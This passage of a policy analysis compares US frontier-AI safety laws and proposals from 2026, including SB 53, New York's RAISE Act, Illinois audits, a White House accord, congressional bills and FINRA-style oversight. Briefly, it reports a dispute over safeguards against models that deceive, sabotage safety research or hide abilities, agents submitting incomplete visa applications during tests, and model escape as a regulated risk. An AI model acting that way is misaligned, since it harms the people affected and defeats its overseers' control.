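A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Firm B to promise less next time. Deception law creates the same incentive. But SB 53 limits how far a developer can cut its promises, because a framework has to address all ten subjects and readers can see where it is empty. Firm A must publish its refusal to use outside evaluators, and a customer or journalist can compare that with Firm B's six weeks.

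Because SB 53 leaves the content of safety frameworks to developers, legislators did not have to decide how long a test should last, and the law does not go out of date each time someone invents a better test. It also avoids the main objection to private rule-making, since no company writes rules for its competitors. However, the law by itself cannot raise the standard of the least careful developer very far.

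### Is $1 million enough?

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue threshold above which a developer counts as large. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%. The EU's 3% limit would allow a $600 million fine for the same company.

If Firm B earns an extra $5 million by releasing its model two weeks early, it still gains $4 million after paying the maximum fine of $1 million. If it has a one-in-two chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, the maximum in the earlier draft, to make the early release unprofitable.

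The limit applies to each violation, so the total could be higher, but the act does not specify how to count violations. Skipping eleven promised tests might be one violation or eleven. A false claim in the release report that the company had followed its framework would be another violation.

Business groups complained that a company might pay $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. The act does not give companies that time, but it ties the fine to the severity of the violation, so a court should not impose the maximum for a missing date.

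The act requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents and forbids them from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller developers therefore face no fine under the act for breaking either duty.

### The first year

SB 53 does not seem to have produced many new frameworks. METR counted twelve just before the act took effect, and Zhu also counted twelve in September 2026. The best-known American developers already had frameworks. Most of the Seoul signatories without one are based outside the United States, and it is not clear that any of them meets both of SB 53's thresholds. These counts do not show whether the existing frameworks became more complete.

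The first prominent allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under its framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking that framework. The watchdog argued that a "high" rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

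OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a co-sponsor of SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

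The dispute is more about what OpenAI promised than about whether the model was safe. SB 53 excuses false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but that exception does not cover breaking a framework. OpenAI would therefore need to show that its reading of the framework was correct, not just sincere. It had explained that reading in the safety report released with the model. If the explanation changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework as well.

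Only the attorney general can seek a penalty in court, so the Midas Project cannot take the case to court itself. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. A lack of public action is therefore weak evidence that officials accepted OpenAI's argument.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both will publish only anonymous totals. With so few developers, the public would learn very little about which companies are careless from a total of two or three incidents.

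### New York's and Illinois's versions

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the act much closer to SB 53. They also cut its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

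Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as built on the same template. They use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and the same ten subjects for a framework. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
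| How the framework must cover each subject | Describe the developer's approach | Describe "in detail" how the developer handles it | Describe the developer's approach |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

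New York's law gives officials more powers and resources than California's. Under the amendments in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its main owners and contacts before it may develop or operate a frontier model in the state. Large developers must also share the cost of running a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, so the office will not depend entirely on the legislature for money. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can make its own rules. It will publish a list of the developers that have filed, which should make any missing developers easy to notice. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets out a fine of only $1,000 a day for not filing, which comes to $365,000 a year.

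Illinois's audits are the largest addition to the Californian model. As Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out, neither of the other states requires one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the procedure:

1. Each year, a large developer hires an auditor with experience of frontier-model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
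2. The auditor gets access to the documents it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

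An audit would make it much harder for Firm B to hide its shortened test. It would do little about Firm A, whose framework is almost empty. The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so Firm A could still receive an excellent report.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced many false pollution readings in Gujarat. Publishing the audit report is a partial safeguard because other experts can criticize careless work, unless redactions hide the parts that matter. California's new law on AI auditors does not require publication.

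Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the state attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, as in California. Other states have been less willing to legislate. Utah's HB 286, which would have required developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children, failed in 2026.

### Can a state make a developer publish its safety plans?

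A developer could argue that these laws compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Courts are most lenient when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A model's release date easily meets the test, but a company's opinion on whether its model could help kill more than 50 people might not.

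The most worrying precedent for California is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). The state had required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, disinformation and similar content. The federal appeals court for the western states held that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies reveal their views on controversial subjects. An AI developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is also controversial, and that a safety framework is not an advertisement.

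California could reasonably reply that SB 53 concerns the safety of a product, not which political opinions people may read on a website. A developer chooses its own thresholds and words, and it can redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why. The act does not require a company to call its model dangerous if its own assessment finds otherwise. The state's case is even stronger for incident reports, because they stay confidential and businesses routinely report accidents to regulators.

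If a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the rest of SB 53 could survive, because the act allows a court to remove one provision and keep the others. But the duty to follow a framework would have much less effect if nobody had to publish one.

Developers persuaded legislators to choose light disclosure requirements over technical rules, and that choice made SB 53 easier to challenge under the First Amendment. The law mostly requires a company to describe what it does, so its central duty is a duty to speak. A law that required six weeks of testing would regulate the company's conduct, and a First Amendment objection to it would be weaker.

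### Do the laws only formalize what companies already did?

The objection comes partly from the laws' own supporters. Anthropic wrote in its letter supporting SB 53, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier developers already followed. The legislature made a similar finding in the act. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires developers to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

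Anthropic argued that, without a legal requirement, competition might lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. SB 53 makes this harder to do secretly, because a company that stops publishing its framework or quietly ignores it now breaks the law. But a company can still cut back openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, so the law protects disclosure from competitive pressure much better than it protects the safety measures themselves.

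SB 53 attaches new legal consequences to existing practices. Before 2026, a watchdog that caught a developer breaking its framework could publish a critical report and hope that the Federal Trade Commission would treat the broken promise as deception. Now it can cite a specific legal duty, and OpenAI had to defend itself by insisting that it had complied with SB 53. A new developer that passes both of the law's thresholds also needs a framework, even if it has never joined the Frontier Model Forum or signed the Seoul commitments.

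In May 2026, New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *S. 10456* (2026), which would go further by setting minimum standards for large developers' frameworks. Another of his bills concerns outside checks on whether a developer follows its framework. Minimum standards would deal with Firm A directly, but somebody would then have to decide how much testing is enough, a decision California left to developers.

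## What would bind every frontier developer in the United States?

California, New York and Illinois have put legal duties on frontier developers, but Congress has not. The closest thing to a national safety code is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official name for AI. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, although both companies had signed the Seoul commitments. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

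The accord describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

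The last three layers test whether the first one works, but none sets how strict the controls must be, so a company with lax controls could pass its audit. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could solve this problem. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

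No court can enforce the accord, which Trump calls "morally binding". Its text says only that turning the four steps into law may make sense "over time". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the accord, like other voluntary codes, could still shape what people expect of companies that did not sign.

### Deadlines without penalties

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, including Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

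The task force has 120 days to report on how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the force adopted its charter. That makes the report due on 12 February 2027, or on 1 February if the period is counted from Trump's announcement. Either way, the report was not yet due in early December, and it had not appeared. The force has also asked the president's science advisers to assess three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and companies' control over their models.

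The force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account reported in The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). But one of its leaders is building a system through which developers would warn the government of breaches and hacks. Clayton said the force was considering making such reports compulsory, according to MeriTalk. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests. To make reporting compulsory for every developer, the force would need Congress or an agency that already has suitable powers.

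On 3 December members of the force met the six signatories and agreed on dates, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. It "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then too.

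These dates make it easier to see whether the signatories are keeping their commitments. But the White House announced no penalty for missing them, and they do not apply to Microsoft, Amazon or any other company that did not sign.

### Three bills in Congress

Binding every developer nationwide would take an act of Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in June 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, as co-author. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer used it only internally.

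In November Trahan was reworking the bill and considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. According to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would require more incident reports and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would displace state laws only if they were weaker than the federal one.

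Anthropic has privately circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties that resemble those in the state laws, such as publishing safety plans and reporting major incidents. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department. The June framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test closes a gap in California's SB 53, under which a start-up that has raised billions but sold little counts as a small developer.

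In September, Senators John Thune (Republican), Ted Cruz (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) were negotiating a third bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

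The table compares these bills with the most detailed proposal for a self-regulatory organization (SRO), which comes from Mark Thomas.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Senate draft | Thomas's SRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Frontier developers | Developers of very large models with high AI revenue or research spending | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations, and firms that offer foreign or open-weight models |
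| Who writes the rules | Congress sets the duties | Congress sets the duties, and developers write their safety plans | Congress sets a duty of care | The SRO, with a federal agency's approval |
| Who checks | Independent auditors | Registered outside evaluators | In dispute | The SRO's staff |
| Who can stop a release | The commerce secretary | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, though the developer can go to court | The SRO, whose tests a model must pass first |
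| State laws | Trahan's version displaces only weaker ones | Displaces some | Displaces them | Uniform national standards |

The biggest difference, shown in the fourth row, is that the three bills let a developer release a model unless the government steps in, while Thomas's plan forbids release until the model has passed. The bills also differ on who has to go to court. Suppose officials decide that a model due out tomorrow could help someone make a biological weapon, and a judge needs ten days to rule. The Senate draft would let the government block the release, and the developer would have to wait for the ruling. Under Anthropic's draft, the release could go ahead unless the judge issued a temporary order at once.

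Anthropic has a particular reason to want a judge involved. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which Anthropic considered excessive, that led the company to disable two of its models temporarily. Anthropic's draft would let the department seek to block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. These limits would protect an unpopular developer from a political ban, but they would also make a justified order slower and harder to get.

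### Who wants a FINRA for AI?

The bills put the main duties in a statute, whereas the FINRA-style proposals let an industry body write the details. In his April article, Thomas suggested turning the Frontier Model Forum into such a body, with compulsory membership. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological danger, for example, its developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. The body could require more safeguards or block the release, and could fine a developer that released a model without finishing the process.

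The idea spread quickly over the summer. According to Thomas, Google published a framework in June that adopts the FINRA structure, which it calls a "FARO". On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the leading laboratories would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its board would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. The body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier, then test those models for dangers, working with government laboratories where national security was involved.

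Hassabis would start with voluntary testing, which could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States once the tests had proved effective. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, writes that developers would submit models at least 30 days before release. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes the period as "up to thirty days", which would make it a maximum instead of a minimum.

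A developer that did not join could ignore the body during the voluntary phase, and the plan does not say who decides when that phase ends. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical reasons for starting voluntarily but told Hassabis's supporters that they needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. The stockbrokers' association that became FINRA was voluntary for more than forty years. A statute could avoid a similar delay by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the supervising agency found that they did not work.

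Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, rivals who rarely agree, both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. The administration was considering a similar plan. Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does, according to the Bloomberg article *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026). The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal in July, but Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear how the regulator would test models, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do.

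Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor. It has more experience with self-regulatory organizations than any other agency, but it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a biological attack. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that already tests models.

The Accord that Trump signed in September is much weaker than any of these plans. It has no common rule-maker or tester, and each company hires its own auditor.

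Thomas thinks the president could begin without Congress by sponsoring a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and exempting it from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy only from developers that met the resulting standards. This would give non-signatories that wanted government contracts a reason to comply, but only a statute could bind those that didn't.

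### Rules without a vote

In Thomas's July design, American developers above the compute threshold would be members and would elect some of the board. Other firms would have to follow rules without any vote:

- **Foreign developers that keep their models private.** American cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified that its US version met the rules.
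- **Developers that publish their models for anyone to download.** These are called open-weight models. The supervising agency, not the SRO, would write the rules for them and keep a register of models that had passed tests at public expense. An American company could offer only a registered model, and would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards.

Both arrangements work through an American intermediary, much as the Takeover Panel once reached foreign bidders through their London banks. If a Chinese developer publishes a powerful open-weight model and ignores American law, the government may be unable to punish the developer, but it can punish a US cloud company that offers the model without clearance.

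Thomas would also have outsiders help fund the SRO, through a charge on companies that sell computing power. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those running foreign models.

He would deny foreign companies a vote mainly for security reasons. Their staff could not get the clearances needed for sensitive tests, and Congress would not let a Chinese company help write American safety rules. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they didn't help write. That comparison is only partly convincing, because a stock exchange wants foreign companies to list, while an AI developer would be happy to see a foreign competitor fail the tests.

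Private foreign models therefore face the greatest risk of unfair treatment, because a body partly run by their competitors would certify them. The supervisor would approve the rules and hear appeals, which should also help the scheme survive a constitutional challenge. Open-weight developers would be safer from their rivals, since a public agency would write their rules, but they would still have less say than under Hassabis's plan.

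### Capture and expertise

Critics of these plans often point to FINRA's own record. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, considers its fines too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. SLCG, a consultancy, found that in the first year FINRA could label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 qualified. That finding is hard to dismiss, even though SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises firms that work on securities lawsuits.

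Thomas replies that companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would move this influence into a public process. The board he proposes would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. Each developer would have an interest in seeing its rivals inspected, and the supervisor could write a rule itself if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one. In April he wanted every member firm to have a board seat, but by July he preferred elections, which make it harder for a single company to push a rule that mainly hurts its competitors.

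His method of choosing independent governors is more doubtful. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. On a board with seven industry and nine independent governors, the nine could pass a rule without any industry votes. But four industry governors could block a candidate, so the industry could gradually exclude people likely to vote for strict rules. Letting the supervisor fill a seat after two rejections would weaken this veto.

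Thomas is also not very worried that rules would keep out new competitors. Frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so he thinks compliance costs would do little to protect incumbents. This is reasonable for the cost of tests, but a rule can also exclude a rival by requiring a method that only incumbents use.

Finding experts is a problem for every proposal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, most people who can test frontier models work for private companies, and outside testers usually see only what a developer chooses to show them. Thomas would borrow developers' staff to help draft rules but have separate, full-time staff enforce them. Compulsory membership would solve the problem of outside testers' limited access, but a voluntary phase would not.

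The article also compares industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for the work of defining what counts as safe. Thomas's charge on computing power makes the SRO less dependent on any one developer, but it does not meet this standard because much of the money would still come from companies with a stake in AI models.

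Some objections apply equally to the bills. An approval may mean little once the developer changes the model, and there is no settled science for measuring the dangers. An organization with early access to every leading model, whether private or public, would also be an obvious target for foreign spies.

### Floor or ceiling?

Under preemption, federal law overrides state law. Congress can set a floor, which replaces only weaker state rules, or a ceiling, which also prevents states from requiring more. The difference matters most for a developer that wants to do only what the law requires.

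Suppose a federal law gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. The table shows which deadline would apply under each approach.

| State | Deadline now | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 72 hours | 7 days |
| A state with no such law | None | 7 days | 7 days |

Either approach would bind developers that no state law reaches. With a floor, a company that operates nationwide would have to meet the strictest state's deadline, and any state could shorten it further. A ceiling would give that company four more days in New York and Illinois and protect it from stricter state deadlines later. If the federal deadline were 24 hours, both approaches would be stricter than every law in the table, and the ceiling would only stop states from setting shorter deadlines later. Whether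 a ceiling is a concession to reluctant developers therefore depends on how demanding the federal rule is and whether Congress keeps it up to date.

Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act sets minimum requirements that states can exceed. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those subjects make up most of what California, New York and Illinois now require. If Anthropic's draft displaced stricter laws as well as weaker ones, the federal evaluations could replace Illinois's annual audits.

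Supporters of a ceiling want companies to follow one set of rules instead of up to fifty. Thomas also sees preemption as the basis for a deal. Companies that want to preempt state laws need votes from legislators who care about safety, and those legislators need the industry to stop blocking a binding federal law. But the deal is hard to reverse, and if the federal regulator later proved weak or underfunded, states could no longer fill the gap.

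The administration can also challenge state laws in court. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that in October the Justice Department set up a task force to coordinate its civil lawsuits on AI, among other work. The task force absorbed a team that grew out of a December 2025 executive order on challenging state AI laws. A successful lawsuit would remove a state's rules without creating a federal duty to replace them, leaving a non-signatory freer than either kind of preemption would.

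### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their totals at at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, any bill that has not passed, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse and need a sponsor to reintroduce it. Thune and Cruz will then be in the minority.

In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin explains that a Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that overriding a veto would be hard.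 He sees signs of broader support for narrower measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

Supporters of regulation also disagree about what to pass. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems, and the federal government to be able to order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator and is now joining the House, proposes independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to work on AI bills.

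Meanwhile, states can keep passing laws. Democrats gained six governorships in November and full control of six more state governments. Each new state law would give the companies another reason to seek a federal ceiling on state rules, but their opponents would have more to lose by accepting one.

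## Who stays out of reach after a code becomes law?

Some developers will stay outside any law that Congress or the states pass. A statute has to define whom it covers, which leaves out anyone who falls just short of the definition. It is also hard to enforce against a company with no staff, property or customers in the country. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's help.

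### Developers below the threshold

Some very capable models fall below the compute thresholds in both California's SB 53 (10^26 operations) and the EU's AI Act (10^25). Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. That is a little over half the EU's threshold and about a seventeenth of California's.

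Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index of general capability, and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 operations, a figure it labels speculative. If it is roughly right, Moonshot matched Grok 4 within seven months using about one eighty-sixth of the compute. A compute threshold that covers this year's dangerous models may therefore not cover equally dangerous models next year.

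A revenue test can also miss developers of highly capable models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a fifth of California's $500 million threshold. It also judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release.

The usual remedy is to let officials designate a developer or model that the thresholds miss. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can decide that a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Thomas would allow case-by-case designation of companies that have plainly organized themselves to avoid the rules. He would also have the supervising agency eventually replace the compute threshold with a test of what models can do. He would not leave this to the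 industry body, because its members could set the boundary to suit themselves.

Designation takes time, which is a serious problem with open weights. Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found the model significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. If the result had been alarming, officials would have had at most eleven days to designate the model and persuade a Chinese company to keep its weights private. A late designation is still useful for a closed model, because the developer can add safeguards on its own servers.

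### Developers abroad

Like the EU's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act claims authority over foreign developers. The Korean law, in force since 22 January 2026, covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. To make these claims enforceable, both laws require some foreign companies to appoint a local representative whom officials can question.

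Article 54 of the AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an EU representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the market. The representative keeps the technical documents, answers the AI Office's requests, and must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. If Kimi K2.5's licence qualifies as open source, Moonshot probably doesn't need a representative for it.

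Korea bases the duty on the company's size. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign AI company without a Korean office may need a representative if it meets any one of these tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million) in the previous year
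- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year

The representative must send the science ministry the results of safety measures for systems above the act's compute threshold, also 10^26 operations. According to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, the law treats the representative's violations as the foreign company's own. When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as examples of firms that would need a representative.

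IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* calls the act "largely an empty shell" and argues that its size tests spare all but the largest foreign companies. That seems overstated, because the AI revenue threshold is only $6.6 million. Z.ai's total revenue was about sixteen times that, though the test may not count all of it.

The penalties are more open to criticism. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to appoint a representative as 30 million won, or about $21,000. That is 0.003% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the first revenue test. The ministry can order a company to suspend a dangerous service, but the maximum fine for disobeying is the same. A company that has paid a fine for disobeying may then have to appoint a representative, if it hasn't already. The ministry is also deferring most fines for at least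 a year, except in cases such as loss of life.

A government has more power over a company that wants customers in its country. Mondaq notes that the European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases, and the Commission has already begun sending developers information requests. But a developer that releases its model's weights for free can close its local service and leave the weights online.

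The United States also controls what foreign developers can buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting advanced American chips remotely. Tang's (2026) *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that overseas data centres serving companies from countries such as China and Russia must identify their end users. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that suppliers need permission to sell advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

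This rule is meant to keep computing power from China, not to make Chinese models safer, but a government could attach safety conditions to the same licences. The rule's threshold also leaves a gap. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, 330 of them could train a model with Kimi K2.5's compute in about 200 days. The rule also does not limit what a Chinese company can do with Chinese chips.

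### How ports bind ships from countries outside a treaty

International shipping has faced the same problem. A ship is mainly subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies, so an owner could try to escape a pollution treaty by registering the ship in a country that never joined. Several maritime treaties close this gap with a "no more favourable treatment" clause.

Under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, member countries must apply its requirements to ships from non-member countries as far as necessary to ensure that those ships get no more favourable treatment. The Maritime Labour Convention has a similar clause in Article V(7). The Bahamas Maritime Authority's *Is the MLC 2006 relevant for shipowners* explains that the convention does not directly apply to ships from countries that have not ratified it. But inspectors can hold these ships to its standards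 when they call at ports in countries that have ratified it. The aim is to stop shipowners from gaining a competitive advantage by using the flag of a country that has not ratified the convention.

*The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 1995* put the rule into British law and apply it to the crew as well as the ship. If inspectors find defects, they can delay or detain the ship until the defects are corrected, and may target it for future inspections.

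The Paris Memorandum (Paris MOU), an agreement among mostly European port authorities, extends the principle to ships that are too small for a treaty's normal requirements, according to the text on the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv. A ship below 400 gross tonnage does not need MARPOL's air-pollution certificate, but Paris MOU's *MARPOL Annex VI Air Pollution* (2023) still tells inspectors to judge whether the condition of the ship and its equipment meets the standard. An AI law could similarly excuse small developers from publishing a framework but still let officials test their models and stop the sale of a dangerous one.

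The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, writes in *Port State Control* that experience has shown inspections "can be extremely effective". The IMO supports the system and has promoted nine regional agreements to coordinate inspections, so its judgement is weaker evidence than a comparison of accidents or defects before and after inspections began. Still, the agreements show that many governments consider inspections workable.

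Thomas's plan would reach foreign developers through cloud companies or resellers, which are the closest equivalent to ports for AI. Port authorities in a region share the work so that they don't all inspect the same ship. Thomas says Google has proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which each country would test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals. The US would then have to trust China's tests, or at least check some of them.

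AI models differ from ships in two important ways. A ship has to keep returning to port to earn money, whereas a model's weights need to enter a country only once. The maritime clause also prevents inspectors from being too lenient with outsiders but not from being too harsh, which is a risk when competitors help certify a foreign model.

### From Moonshot to a private computer

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that an outside developer intercepted the tool's internet traffic within hours and found Kimi's name. Cursor then confirmed that it had used the model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the commercial licence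 ran through Fireworks, a company that hosts models for others.

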